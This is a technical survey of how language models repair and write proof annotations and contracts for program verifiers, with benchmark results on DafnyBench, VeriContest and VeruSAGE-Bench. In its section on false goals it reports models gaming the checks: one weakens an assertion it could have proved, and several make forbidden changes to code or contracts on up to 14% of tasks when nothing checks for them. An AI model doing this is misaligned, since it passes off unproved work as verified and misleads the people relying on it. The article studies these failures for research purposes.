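Some proofs need hints that have more to do with how the prover works than with the program. In another of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, a loop counts how often a value occurs in an array `a`. The invariant describes the first *i* entries, `a[..i]`, and the postcondition describes the whole array, `a[..]`. The two are the same when the loop ends, because *i* is then the length of the array, but Dafny doesn't infer this until somebody adds the assertion `a[..] == a[..a.Length]`. The same line helps with many other array programs. An expert wrote eight general hints of this kind, and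 the model selects the relevant ones after a failed attempt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hints raised the success rate on the DafnyBench programs by 10 percentage points, while pruning added 3.

A system can also expand its hint library from experience. Jia and colleagues' system, VeriSkill, maintains a "skill", a document of instructions that an agent consults on every task. After a batch of failures, VeriSkill sets aside those that the skill could not have prevented, such as true VCs that the prover could not prove. It groups the rest by the kind of proof step that was missing, writes a general lesson for a group, and tests the lesson on similar tasks that it did not use to write it. It adds the lesson to the skill only if the lesson also improves results on a separate set of validation tasks.

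With Claude Opus 4.8, the finished skill raised the success rate from 57% to 75% in Frama-C and from 38% to 84% in VeriFast, two verifiers for C. A VeriFast skill that an expert with seven years of experience wrote by hand lowered the success rate to 24%. These figures measure more than annotation repair. Jia and colleagues removed all annotations from the C programs, including the contracts, so the agent had to write contracts too.

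### DafnyBench, 2024 to 2026

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) has the longest record of results on pure annotation repair. It collects 782 Dafny programs that verify, most of them from GitHub, and removes their assertions and loop invariants. A model had to put back enough of these for the program to verify again, without markers showing where the deleted lines had been. It had ten attempts at each program and received Dafny's error messages after every failure.

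Dafny verified 26.9% of the stripped programs with no help. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached 67.8%, so it solved at least 56% of the programs that needed annotations. The leading models succeeded on about 54% of programs at the first attempt and about 65% by the fifth, and further attempts added little. Loughridge and colleagues concluded that either the models used the error messages poorly or the underlying task was too hard for them. Success rates were also lower for longer programs and for programs with more text missing.

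Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, reran the test with the original prompts and newer models. Claude Opus 4.1 verified 89.2% of the programs, and 96.8% were verified by at least one model. The abstract's figure for progress, "from 68% to 96%", therefore compares one model in 2024 with a group of models in 2025. Between single models, the improvement is from 68% to 89%. Different models failed on different programs, so a team with access to several could gain about 8 percentage points by trying them all.

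In 2026, DafnyPro reached 86.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that scored about 70% in a plain repair loop. Of that gain, 3.6 points came from fixing 70 of the 782 benchmark programs, which the script that deleted the annotations had left unable to compile. AxDafny then verified 725 programs, or 92.7%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Breen and colleagues report a lead of 6.5 points over the best earlier result, but they use DafnyPro as the baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than DafnyPro in the 2025 rerun, and AxDafny's lead over it is 3.5 points.

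| Study | Model and method | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues, 2024 | Dafny with no annotations added | 26.9% |
| | Claude 3 Opus, ten attempts | 67.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% |
| | At least one of several models | 96.8% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with pruning and hints, ten attempts | 86.2% |
| Breen and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 54.6% |
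| | GPT-5.5 in AxDafny | 88.9% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 68.5% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro in AxDafny | 92.7% |

At its first attempt, GPT-5.5 did no better than the leading models of 2024. With feedback, however, it went on to 88.9%, while they had stalled at around 65%. The prompts and settings differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that models have improved more at using a verifier's errors than at writing annotations without them. Breen and colleagues report gains of 25% to 33% over 15 iterations, depending on the model, and most of the gain came in the first five. (These are evidently percentage points, since they roughly match the differences between the one-attempt and final scores.)

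A model's score also depends on what counts as an annotation. In the standard test, the model restores assertions and invariants. When Breen and colleagues also let GPT-5.5 add helper lemmas, its score rose from 88.9% to 92.0%. Lemmas don't change what a program does, so there is little reason to forbid them outside a benchmark.

DafnyBench is now of limited use for comparing the best models. Few of its programs remain unsolved, and many of the original, fully annotated versions have been on GitHub since 2023 or earlier, so any recent model may have seen them in training.

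### VeriContest: one attempt or ten

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is newer and much harder. It contains competitive-programming problems from the websites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a Verus contract, Rust code and a checked proof. In the proof task, the model receives the contract and the code and may add only annotations. The median problem has 33 lines of code, and its reference proof has 94 lines, including a dozen loop invariants.

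In the November 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5.5 proved 13.82% of the 1,006 problems in one attempt. That was the best score of ten models, though Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were within 1.5 points. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) quote 13.95% from an earlier version.

A single attempt is an odd way to test proof writing, since hardly anyone writes 94 lines of annotations without running the verifier. To build the benchmark, Xie and colleagues wrote the first 91 proofs by hand and had a coding agent, running an older model than GPT-5.5, produce most of the others by repeated repair. If the agent had no proof after 20 minutes, an expert stepped in. If there was still no proof after another 20 minutes, they dropped the problem, which removed 354 problems in total. Every problem in the benchmark therefore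 has a proof that an agent, an expert or both could finish fairly quickly with a verifier.

They also compared two ways of using extra attempts on a representative subset of 200 problems. When GPT-5.5 started afresh each time, without seeing its earlier failures, its success rate rose from 10.5% after one attempt to 20.5% after ten. When it instead revised its last proof using Verus's error messages, it solved 48.5% after ten rounds of repair. The model and the problems were the same, so most of the 28-point difference must come from the feedback. The gains from repair slowed from 7 points between the first and second rounds to 1.5 between the ninth and tenth.

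In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues ran the same Verus task with Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, which add 527 to 1,777 lines. The model saw only the contract and the code, and had no tools beyond the verifier's output. It proved 18 problems at the first attempt and 49 within ten. The median successful run took two attempts, six minutes and $0.92.

### The Lean-backed run

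The rerun was a side experiment. Serbanuta and colleagues work at Asymptotic, which makes a verifier called Rust-Prover, and they mainly wanted to solve the whole benchmark with it. Rust-Prover restates each Verus contract in its own notation, translates the contract and the code into Lean, and generates one or more theorems stating that the code meets the contract. An agent then writes the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them. The agent may not change the code or the theorems. The task is much like annotation repair, except that the agent has to write a complete proof instead of enough annotations for a solver to find one.

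A model still has to find the loop invariants. One of the problems is to reverse the digits of an integer. The code keeps the digits it has yet to process in `cur` and the reversed digits in `res`. For 123, the pair starts as (123, 0) and becomes (12, 3), (1, 32) and then (0, 321). Claude Opus 5.5 used the invariant that neither number is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same answer. The Flip_onto invariant uses the same idea. The model needed three official checks and about two minutes, and wrote about 150 lines of Lean.

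Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, covering all 1,007 problems that were in the benchmark in September 2026. It was allowed 40 official checks and three hours per theorem, and never needed more than seven checks. Lean accepted 944 of the proofs (71%) at the first official check, 238 at the second and 89 at the third. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the most expensive cost $5.67. With three agents working in parallel, the whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792.

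The agents could run Lean on scratch copies as often as they liked between official checks, and they did most of their revising on those copies. The first official check was therefore not necessarily an agent's first attempt, so the 71% can't be compared with the 18 out of 50 in Verus.

The result also depends on the restated contracts being as strong as the originals. Test suites confirmed 658 of them. Agents reviewed most of the rest and found none that were wrong or weaker, but they only sampled two groups, which left 138 contracts neither tested nor reviewed. To translate 27 of the problems, the team also had to re-encode part of the code or the contract, for instance by replacing characters with bytes.

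Serbanuta and colleagues then gave ten of the theorems to nine models at five levels of reasoning effort, with at most ten official checks each.

| Model | Proved at lowest effort | Proved at highest effort | Cost per proved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.59–$7.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.20–$3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.94–$2.56 |
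| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.44–$1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $2.21–$2.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.39–$0.49 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.00–$1.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | $0.17–$0.22 |

Ten theorems are too few to rank the top models, but their costs clearly differ. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every setting for about a ninth of what Claude Fable 5.1 cost at its cheapest.

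Cheap models could also do most of the harder work. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort, proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus the longest. In another run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and Opus took over the ones it failed. Luna proved 1,146 and Opus the other 179, at a recorded cost of $643, although some of Luna's sessions left no usage record. Claude Haiku 5.5 then attempted the ten theorems on which that run had spent the most. At its lowest effort it gave up on each within about two minutes, but at its two highest settings it proved all ten. A cheap model giving up early is therefore weak evidence that it cannot prove a theorem.

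De Moura argued that a solver gives a model too little feedback to learn from, while Lean shows it the state of an unfinished proof. These results give that argument little support, at least for programs of this size. Of the 50 problems in the Verus rerun, 47 were also in the Lean run. Opus 5.5 proved all 47 in Lean, where it had better tools and more examples, but it also proved 49 of the 50 in Verus with only error messages as feedback. Lean still has another advantage, because when a program passes Verus, nobody can recheck the solver's result outside Verus.

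### Feedback, newer models, tools and memory

GPT-5.5 scored 14% and Opus 5.5 scored 98% on the same kind of task, but several things differed between the two results. Iteration accounts for a large part of the gap. With it, GPT-5.5 reached 48.5% on the 200-problem subset, and Opus 5.5 went from solving 18 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs to solving 49.

The model matters at least as much. Opus 5.5 solved 36% of those 50 problems at the first attempt, before iteration could help, while GPT-5.5 solved 14% of a set that includes many easier problems. The model sweep in Lean is better controlled, because every model had the same instructions and the same limit on official checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every theorem it tried at every effort setting, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten from medium effort upward.

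Tools and hints seem to matter most for weaker models. DafnyPro's eight hints raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10 points, yet Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher without them. In the main Lean run, agents could consult other accepted proofs, so some theorems may have been easy because a similar one had already been proved. Agents couldn't do this in the Luna-first run, but Luna and Opus together still proved all 1,325 theorems.

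Memory is harder to rule out. The reference proofs for VeriContest have been public on GitHub since May 2026, and Opus 5.5 is newer than that, so it may have seen the proofs it was asked to write in the Verus rerun. But a model that had memorised a proof would probably get it right immediately, and Opus 5.5 failed at its first attempt on 32 of the 50. For the Lean run, there were no published proofs. The model might still have recalled an invariant from the Verus version, such as the one for reversing digits, and the invariant is often the hardest part to find, but it still had to build a Lean proof around it. Memory may have made some of the proofs easier, but it is unlikely to explain why the model succeeded on every problem.

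### Open models

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have had much less success, especially the small ones. In 2024, CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, verified 28.0% of DafnyBench, about one percentage point more than could be verified without a model. On VeriContest, feedback hardly helped the two smallest models. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 2.5% of the 200-problem subset after either one or ten rounds of repair, less than the 3.5% it solved with ten fresh attempts. Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, reached only 4.0% with repair, although it can write working Rust for over 80% of the problems.

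Larger open models do better on easier programs. In the 2025 rerun of DafnyBench, GLM-4.5 verified 81.6% of the 278 programs it attempted, and DeepSeek V3.1 verified 73.8% of 621.

Training also helps. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 31,000 examples drawn from larger models' attempts, including failed ones. On 197 DafnyBench programs held out of the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 68% within five attempts and the 14-billion-parameter model about 70%. Both roughly match the best model of 2024 and are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

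Two other studies had similar results, although their models wrote whole programs and not just annotations. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models with Dafny's verification results as the reward and raised their pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS 120B on only 11 problems and found that it went from no verified programs to nine (82%) once it received a function signature and the verifier's errors.

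### Larger and concurrent programs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, self-contained programs. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) tested annotation repair on concurrent code, in which several threads share data and a proof must cover every order in which they might act. The code came from four open-source projects, including a memory allocator and a library for an operating system. In 75 tasks, the researchers removed annotations, usually for a single function. In another 17, they removed all the selected proofs from a whole module.

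Four coding agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna with 20 minutes per task, repaired 75% to 85% of the single gaps but only 29% to 47% of the modules. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that coordinating several repairs is harder than making them one at a time, but the rate could fall this much even if coordination added no difficulty. The modules average about four gaps each, and an agent that closes each gap 80% of the time would close four independent gaps only 41% of the time. The agents also had the same 20 minutes for a whole module as for a single gap.

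Stronger models would probably do better than GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model whose successor was the weakest of the current models in the Lean sweep. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than Opus 5.5, solved five of the seven single gaps that all four agents had failed to solve, but only one of the seven modules that were still unsolved.

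## Why annotation repair fails when it fails

Each of the four causes of an unproved VC needs a different repair, but the verifier usually reports only the line and the kind of check that failed, such as an invariant, assertion or overflow check. A model that misidentifies the cause can use up its whole budget on the wrong repair.

### Invariants that are true but too weak

Loops cause a large share of the failures in small programs. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had open models annotate C programs and found more errors in loop invariants than in any other kind of annotation. But it counted errors by comparing the text with a reference solution, so a correct invariant that was worded differently could count as an error. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), 31% of the outputs from three models verified, but only 11% of the outputs for functions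 with loops did.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, give an example in which the wording of the feedback decides the outcome. A variable *a* starts at 0. A loop counts *j* from 1 to *m*, and each pass either adds 1 to *a* or subtracts 1 from it. After the loop, the program asserts that −*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *m*. ChatGPT-4o proposed an invariant with three clauses:

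- −(*j* − 1) ≤ *a* ≤ *j* − 1
- *j* ≥ 1
- *m* > 0

All three are true before and after every pass, and the first contains the main idea of the proof. But none sets an upper bound on *j*. When the loop ends, the prover can establish only that *j* > *m*, so it cannot rule out *m* = 2, *j* = 10 and *a* = 9, which violates the assertion.

Li and colleagues first told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient. The model replaced the first clause with −*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *m*, which is the assertion itself. The new clause is true in every real run, but the prover can't show that a pass through the loop preserves it, because if *a* is already *m*, another pass could make it *m* + 1. The Flip_onto students made much the same mistake when they copied the postcondition into the invariant.

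The researchers then asked the model to prove, in ordinary language, that its original invariants implied the assertion. The model wrote that *j* > *m* at the end of the loop, then substituted *j* = *m* + 1. A separate session translated this step into the formula "*j* > *m* implies *j* = *m* + 1", which Z3 showed to be false. Given the feedback that this step didn't follow, the model added the missing clause, *j* ≤ *m* + 1, and the program verified.

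Their tool, LORIS, automates this procedure for one failed VC at a time. It checks each step of the model's argument separately. If a step is false, LORIS still assumes it when checking later steps, so that one mistake doesn't make them all look wrong.

On 460 C programs with one loop each, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, while two earlier tools, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, succeeded in about 85%. On 50 programs with nonlinear arithmetic, LORIS succeeded in 83% of runs, while LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv succeeded in 39% and 76% respectively. LORIS improved on tools that already give the model fairly informative feedback, in the form of counterexamples. But those tools also assemble an invariant from the model's answers differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the feedback. LORIS used two to four times as many tokens per success, and with the weaker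 GPT-4o-mini it did slightly worse than Clause2Inv.

The translation into formulas can also be wrong. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A bad translation wastes a round at worst, because Frama-C still checks the final answer.

Checking single steps helps less when the model is wrong about the program as a whole. In one failed run, the loop had a branch that negated a variable *y* but could never execute, because its conditions contradicted facts that held throughout the loop. The model treated negative values of *y* as possible, and after feedback it kept refining its invariants for those values.

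In another run, the model wrote a correct clause stating that either *j* = 2*k* + 2 or *k* = 0, but left out that the variable `flag` determines which. The compiler could not prove that each pass through the loop preserves this clause. The clause needed to be more specific and mention `flag`, but the model either deleted it or weakened it until it was easy to preserve and useless for proving the assertion. The message that an invariant "is not preserved" can mean that the invariant claims too much or too little.

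The error message can also point to the wrong part of the program. *KVerus* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a function that looks for one list inside another, with the precondition that the first list is no longer than the second. Verus reported a possible overflow in the loop condition, where the code subtracts one length from the other. The subtraction was safe, but Verus couldn't prove it because the loop invariant didn't repeat the precondition. The KVerus system detected that the error was in a loop and added the relevant page of the Verus guide to the prompt. The model then copied the precondition into the invariant.

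A counterexample would often resolve such cases, but Verus rarely produces a usable one. According to *ExVerus* (2026), Verus handles features such as ownership (Rust's rules about which part of a program controls a piece of data) before it generates the verification conditions, and loses much of the information about the source code in doing so. ExVerus therefore has a model write a separate solver query that imitates the failure using the program's own variables.

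### Annotations the proof does not need

When a model adds a false invariant that the proof doesn't need, Dafny's error message is accurate but prompts the model to fix a clause it should delete. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Banerjee and colleagues gained 12 percentage points from automatic pruning on a Dafny version of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, which was more than they gained on DafnyBench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain on HumanEval was 6 points, perhaps because the newer model proposed fewer bad clauses.

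Models also add true statements that the solver doesn't need. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust. On the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved, it added a median of 24 lines of proof where human experts had added 9. In one proof, it wrote 16 lines of careful argument after a single line that was already sufficient. The model could not predict which steps the solver would prove automatically, so it wrote them all out. The extra lines use tokens and make the proof harder to read, and in a large proof they can slow the solver down.

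### Goals that are false

If the code or the contract is wrong, no annotation can complete the proof. A model is then most useful if it reports that the goal is false and gives a counterexample.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a false lemma in an unfinished part of Atmosphere, an operating system verified with Verus. The lemma stated that if you remove the first element of any non-empty sequence, the rest doesn't contain that element. After Verus had rejected several proofs, the model produced the counterexample [1, 1], where removing the first 1 leaves another. It proposed restricting the lemma to sequences without duplicates. Yang and colleagues report that it found five lemmas in the same file whose specifications needed adjusting, and human experts confirmed all five. The whole file took 12 minutes and cost $11.

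The prompt for the main benchmark, by contrast, told models to keep editing their annotations until Verus showed no errors, and never to change the code or the contracts. That was reasonable because every task had a known proof, but in unfinished software the same prompt would not allow a model to stop when the goal is false. KVerus, for example, proved that 10 of 15 operations in a memory-management module preserved the module's invariants, but Liu and colleagues had to inspect the other five by hand to discover that the specifications were at fault.

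Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, look for false statements automatically by running a Python version of each program on random inputs to see whether a proposed invariant ever fails. They do this before attempting a proof, and again for any proof failure that remains after every attempt to help the solver. Seven proof failures reached this second check, and all seven came from false statements.

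The same tool can expose an invariant that is true but too weak. It takes a state from a real run, changes some of the values while keeping the invariant true, and executes one pass of the loop. If the invariant is false afterwards, the model has a concrete starting state to rule out. For the clause −*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *m*, the tool might start from *m* = 3 and *a* = 0, change *a* to 3, and find that the next pass makes it 4. A failure proves that the invariant is too weak, but passing the test doesn't prove that it is strong enough, because random testing can miss such states.

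A model that can't find a proof may also change the goal. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the program asserted that every entry of an array was 0. The model rewrote the assertion to allow a 1 at positions above about 16 million. The array could have no more than 100,000 entries, so the exception never applied, but the model did not account for this and weakened an assertion that it could have proved.

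In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2% when they had no tool to check for forbidden changes. With the tool, every rate fell below 1.5%, and the remaining cases tended to occur when the model couldn't find a proof. An option to report that a goal is false might reduce cheating further, but these experiments didn't test one. Such a report should come with a counterexample, since otherwise a model could use it to give up on a goal that is merely difficult.

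### Goals that are true but too hard for the solver

A solver may fail to prove a true formula even when it has every fact it needs. A common reason is a quantifier, such as the "for all" in "for all *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, *a*[*i*] ≤ *m*". The solver can't try every value of *i*, so it substitutes expressions that already appear in the problem. If *k* appears, it may add the fact that *a*[*k*] ≤ *m* whenever *k* is in range.

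The solver misses the fact that would finish the proof if it picks too few expressions, and runs out of time if it picks too many. New facts can also introduce new expressions. From "every node has a parent", the solver can derive that a node's parent has a parent, then that this parent has one too, and so on, without getting closer to the goal.

A harmless edit, such as adding a true assertion, can break a proof because it gives the solver more expressions to try and may lead it down a much longer path. Dafny also normally sends several assertions to the solver together, so a proof that succeeds on its own can time out in a group. The timeout message shows where the solver ran out of time, but not which facts it spent that time on.

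Wesselink and colleagues reorganise the proof using measurements of the solver's work. In their workflow, Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 starts from a published algorithm and writes a contract, which a human approves and locks. Claude then generates the Dafny and Python versions, tests the contract and the invariants on random inputs, and drafts a proof. It gets each obligation to verify separately before working on the complete file. A tool lists the obligations that use the most "resource units", Z3's count of its work.

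The clearest example is the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points in a network that every route from the start to a given destination must pass through. At one stage, verifying its main method produced 36 timeouts and used 2.1 billion resource units. The fix was to hide the definitions behind names, so that the solver could use the fact that a named property was true but not the long formula it stood for. Small lemmas then revealed only the definitions they needed and passed a single fact back to the main method. This removed all 36 timeouts and reduced resource use to 144 million units.

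Hiding only some of the definitions often failed, but all 11 documented cases in which the team hid them consistently ended in a verified method.

Another technique is to send each assertion to the solver separately. For one version of the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, which finds groups of mutually connected points in a network, this reduced the solver's work from 113 million units to 5 million. For Borůvka's algorithm, which connects the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight, the solver ran out of memory until the team also hid part of the context. Since the same change can help one proof and ruin another, Claude has to measure the effect each time.

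The workflow produced verified versions of 37 algorithms in over 74,000 lines of Dafny. They include the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which apparently nobody had verified by machine before. Several proofs had made no progress for weeks until the team added its measuring tools. But Wesselink and colleagues ran no controlled comparison, and the models had probably seen these well-known algorithms in training. A related algorithm was still unfinished at 16,658 lines.

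Proofs can also break when nobody has edited them. CortenMM, the memory-management module that KVerus worked on, needed eight updates in six months to keep up with new versions of Verus. AutoVerus, an earlier repair system, proved 234 of 313 small tasks with the March 2025 version of Verus but only 178 with the August version, which had begun to require explicit termination measures in places where older examples had none. KVerus, which looks up current documentation, went from 254 tasks proved to 251. Documentation helps when the rules have changed, but is unlikely to help when only the solver's search order has.

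### Continuing an unfinished proof

An agent that has completed nine of the ten steps in a Lean proof can keep those nine and work on the tenth, whereas a solver timeout doesn't show how close the proof was to succeeding. This is probably the strongest version of de Moura's case for Lean, though Serbanuta and colleagues found little difference on small programs.

An agent can get some of the same benefit in Verus by splitting the argument into lemmas and intermediate assertions, with `assume` as a placeholder for the steps not yet proved. Human experts had left 17 functions in Atmosphere partly proved in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of them when it could see the partial proofs, but only 6 when it started from scratch. The experts had chosen good places to divide the proofs, which the model often couldn't do alone.

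Complete Lean proofs take more writing, but an agent can use hundreds of thousands of library lemmas, while the Verus library has only hundreds.

### Whole systems

Proofs about whole systems contain few loops. In VeruSAGE-Bench, loop invariants make up less than 2% of the proof text that human experts wrote. The average task has about 500 lines of specification to understand and uses 2.6 helper lemmas. Success varied widely by model and project.

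| Model and release date | All 849 tasks | Anvil library | Atmosphere | Anvil controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 17% | 25% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 64% | 86% | 62% | 24% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 50% | 77% | 43% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 81% | 100% | 83% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 94% | 100% | 93% | 83% |

Tasks from the Anvil library, which handles statements about time, average 29 lines of specification, while those from the Anvil controller, which manages computer clusters, average 2,037. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores on Atmosphere, because its code wasn't public when the researchers began their experiments.

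The controller is hard for much the same reason as a loop. A running system behaves like one large loop in which each pass is an event, and every possible event must preserve the property being proved. Often the property can't be proved in its original form, so the human experts strengthened it until every event preserved it. Yang and colleagues identify this as a main reason that both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 fail.

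In the main test, the models could see the statements, but not the proofs, of the helper lemmas that the experts had used. These statements show how to divide the problem. When the researchers removed them from the 460 tasks that had any, Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57% and Opus 4.5's from 92% to 87%. On the controller, Opus proved only 41% of these harder tasks, at an average cost of $96 each. One controller task cost over $500 and ended with the message that the "SMT solver is not able to connect the facts". These models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

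In another project, a page table for an operating system, Sonnet 4.5 often kept trying to view hidden definitions when the available lemmas were enough. Hiding definitions to make a proof easier for the solver can therefore make it harder for the model.

The number of errors can also be a misleading measure of progress. Splitting one difficult assertion into four easier ones may turn one error into four, even though the proof is closer. AutoVerus keeps whichever version has the fewest errors, and with o4-mini it solved only 20% of the tasks. Yang and colleagues built an agent with more flexible rules, which raised o4-mini from 17% to 41% but lowered Sonnet 4.5 from 81% to 67%. They think the agent forced the stronger model to take small steps, fixing one error at a time. In one task, Sonnet working freely wrote a 53-line change and finished in two and a half minutes. Under the agent's rules,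 it found a proof only after the 20-minute limit.

VeruSAGE-Bench puts everything a proof depends on into one file. In a real project, the model must first find it, and an error message can't make up for a lemma the model has never seen. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 359 tasks whose proofs depend on code in several files. It proved 4.5% of them with up to ten rounds of ordinary feedback from Verus, and 51% with KVerus, which collects the relevant definitions and searches for useful lemmas. On CortenMM, KVerus proved 52 of 166 tasks, but only 7 without the lemma search and 10 without the definitions.

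*Vero* (2026) tests whole repositories in Lean, where an agent must write both the code and the proofs. The strongest agent met over 80% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of 43 repositories. It failed to find invariants that several parts of a program could share, build up reusable lemmas, and keep the whole repository consistent. Lean's more detailed feedback about each unfinished proof did not solve these problems, which concern how the proofs fit together.

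## When the model writes the contract

Annotation repair starts from an existing contract, but most new code starts from a request in ordinary language. If a model turns that request into a contract and then writes the code, the verifier checks the model's code against the model's own contract.

In an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The model writes a postcondition stating only that the result is at least 0, and code that always returns 0. The program verifies because 0 satisfies the postcondition, but for [5, 3, 7] it returns 0 instead of 7. The proof is called vacuous because it establishes nothing about the behaviour the user wanted.

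Even a better verifier could not check that a contract matches what the user wants. A successful proof shows that the program's output satisfies the postcondition for every input the precondition allows. The user needs an acceptable output for every valid input. This follows if the precondition allows every valid input and the postcondition accepts only right outputs for those inputs. But both conditions depend on what the user would accept, which exists only as an English request and whatever the user had in mind, so no prover can check them. Even if the request is written as a formula, somebody still has to check that the formula matches it.

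Requests also leave a lot undecided. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether "correct" means memory safety, the order in which entries come out, or threads never blocking one another, and whether to assume the machine can run out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in specifications being hard, but somebody does have to make these choices.

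No proof can show that a contract matches the intent, but one example can show that it doesn't. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search for the first position of a number in a sorted array, which returns −1 if the number is absent. A contract for this search can go wrong in four ways.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Forbids repeated numbers | A program that fails on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] can verify |
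| Precondition too loose | Doesn't require a sorted array | A correct binary search cannot verify |
| Postcondition too strict | Doesn't allow −1 | No program can verify, because the number may be absent |
| Postcondition too loose | Allows any position that holds the number | A program that returns 3 instead of 1 for 20 can verify |

Two of these errors make the verifier reject correct programs, which is annoying but noticeable, while the other two let it accept incorrect ones. An overly strict precondition may still show up when a caller has to prove it, but not if the input comes from outside the verified program.

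A precondition can even be so strict that no input satisfies it, and then any code verifies. Tolmach and Klaus quote a case from mathematics in which a model translated a false statement into Lean. The statement was that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model made *x* a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the Lean version is provable.

### Proofs without a postcondition

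Vempaty and colleagues separate three questions that a single "verified" figure combines: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to a named specification, and whether that specification captures the request. They applied the first two to a system that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that used a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

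The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original paper, probably explains most of this gap. Its worked example is a method with no postcondition and some expected results, which Dafny checks at run time but assumes during the proof. The model followed the pattern, and 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about the result. Most of the code was still right, since 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the proofs were no evidence of that.

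The 1.9% figure is too strict a measure of meaningful contracts. A postcondition written directly on the method, such as "the result is 2*x*", can express everything the user wanted and still fail the check because it uses nothing from the specification file. The check would also pass a named predicate that is always true. The 5.3% of accepted programs that had any postcondition is a more useful figure, because it is an upper limit on the share whose proofs could cover the result.

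Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, does require a postcondition tied to a named specification. It translates verified Dafny code into Rust, which they ran on hidden tests. On a Rust version of MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on the LeetCode part of VeriContest. Weak contracts are the obvious explanation, but the same failures could come from faults in the translation to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves, or from running out of time or memory. The totals don't show how many failures each cause explains.

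They also checked the contracts of the 1,316 LeetCode programs that had verified and passed all the tests, comparing each contract with VeriContest's reference precondition and with known right and wrong outputs. Only 535 contracts (41%) passed. Some of the others may have been good contracts that the tools could not process, but many belonged to apparently correct programs whose proofs covered something other than what was requested.

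### How often models get the contract right

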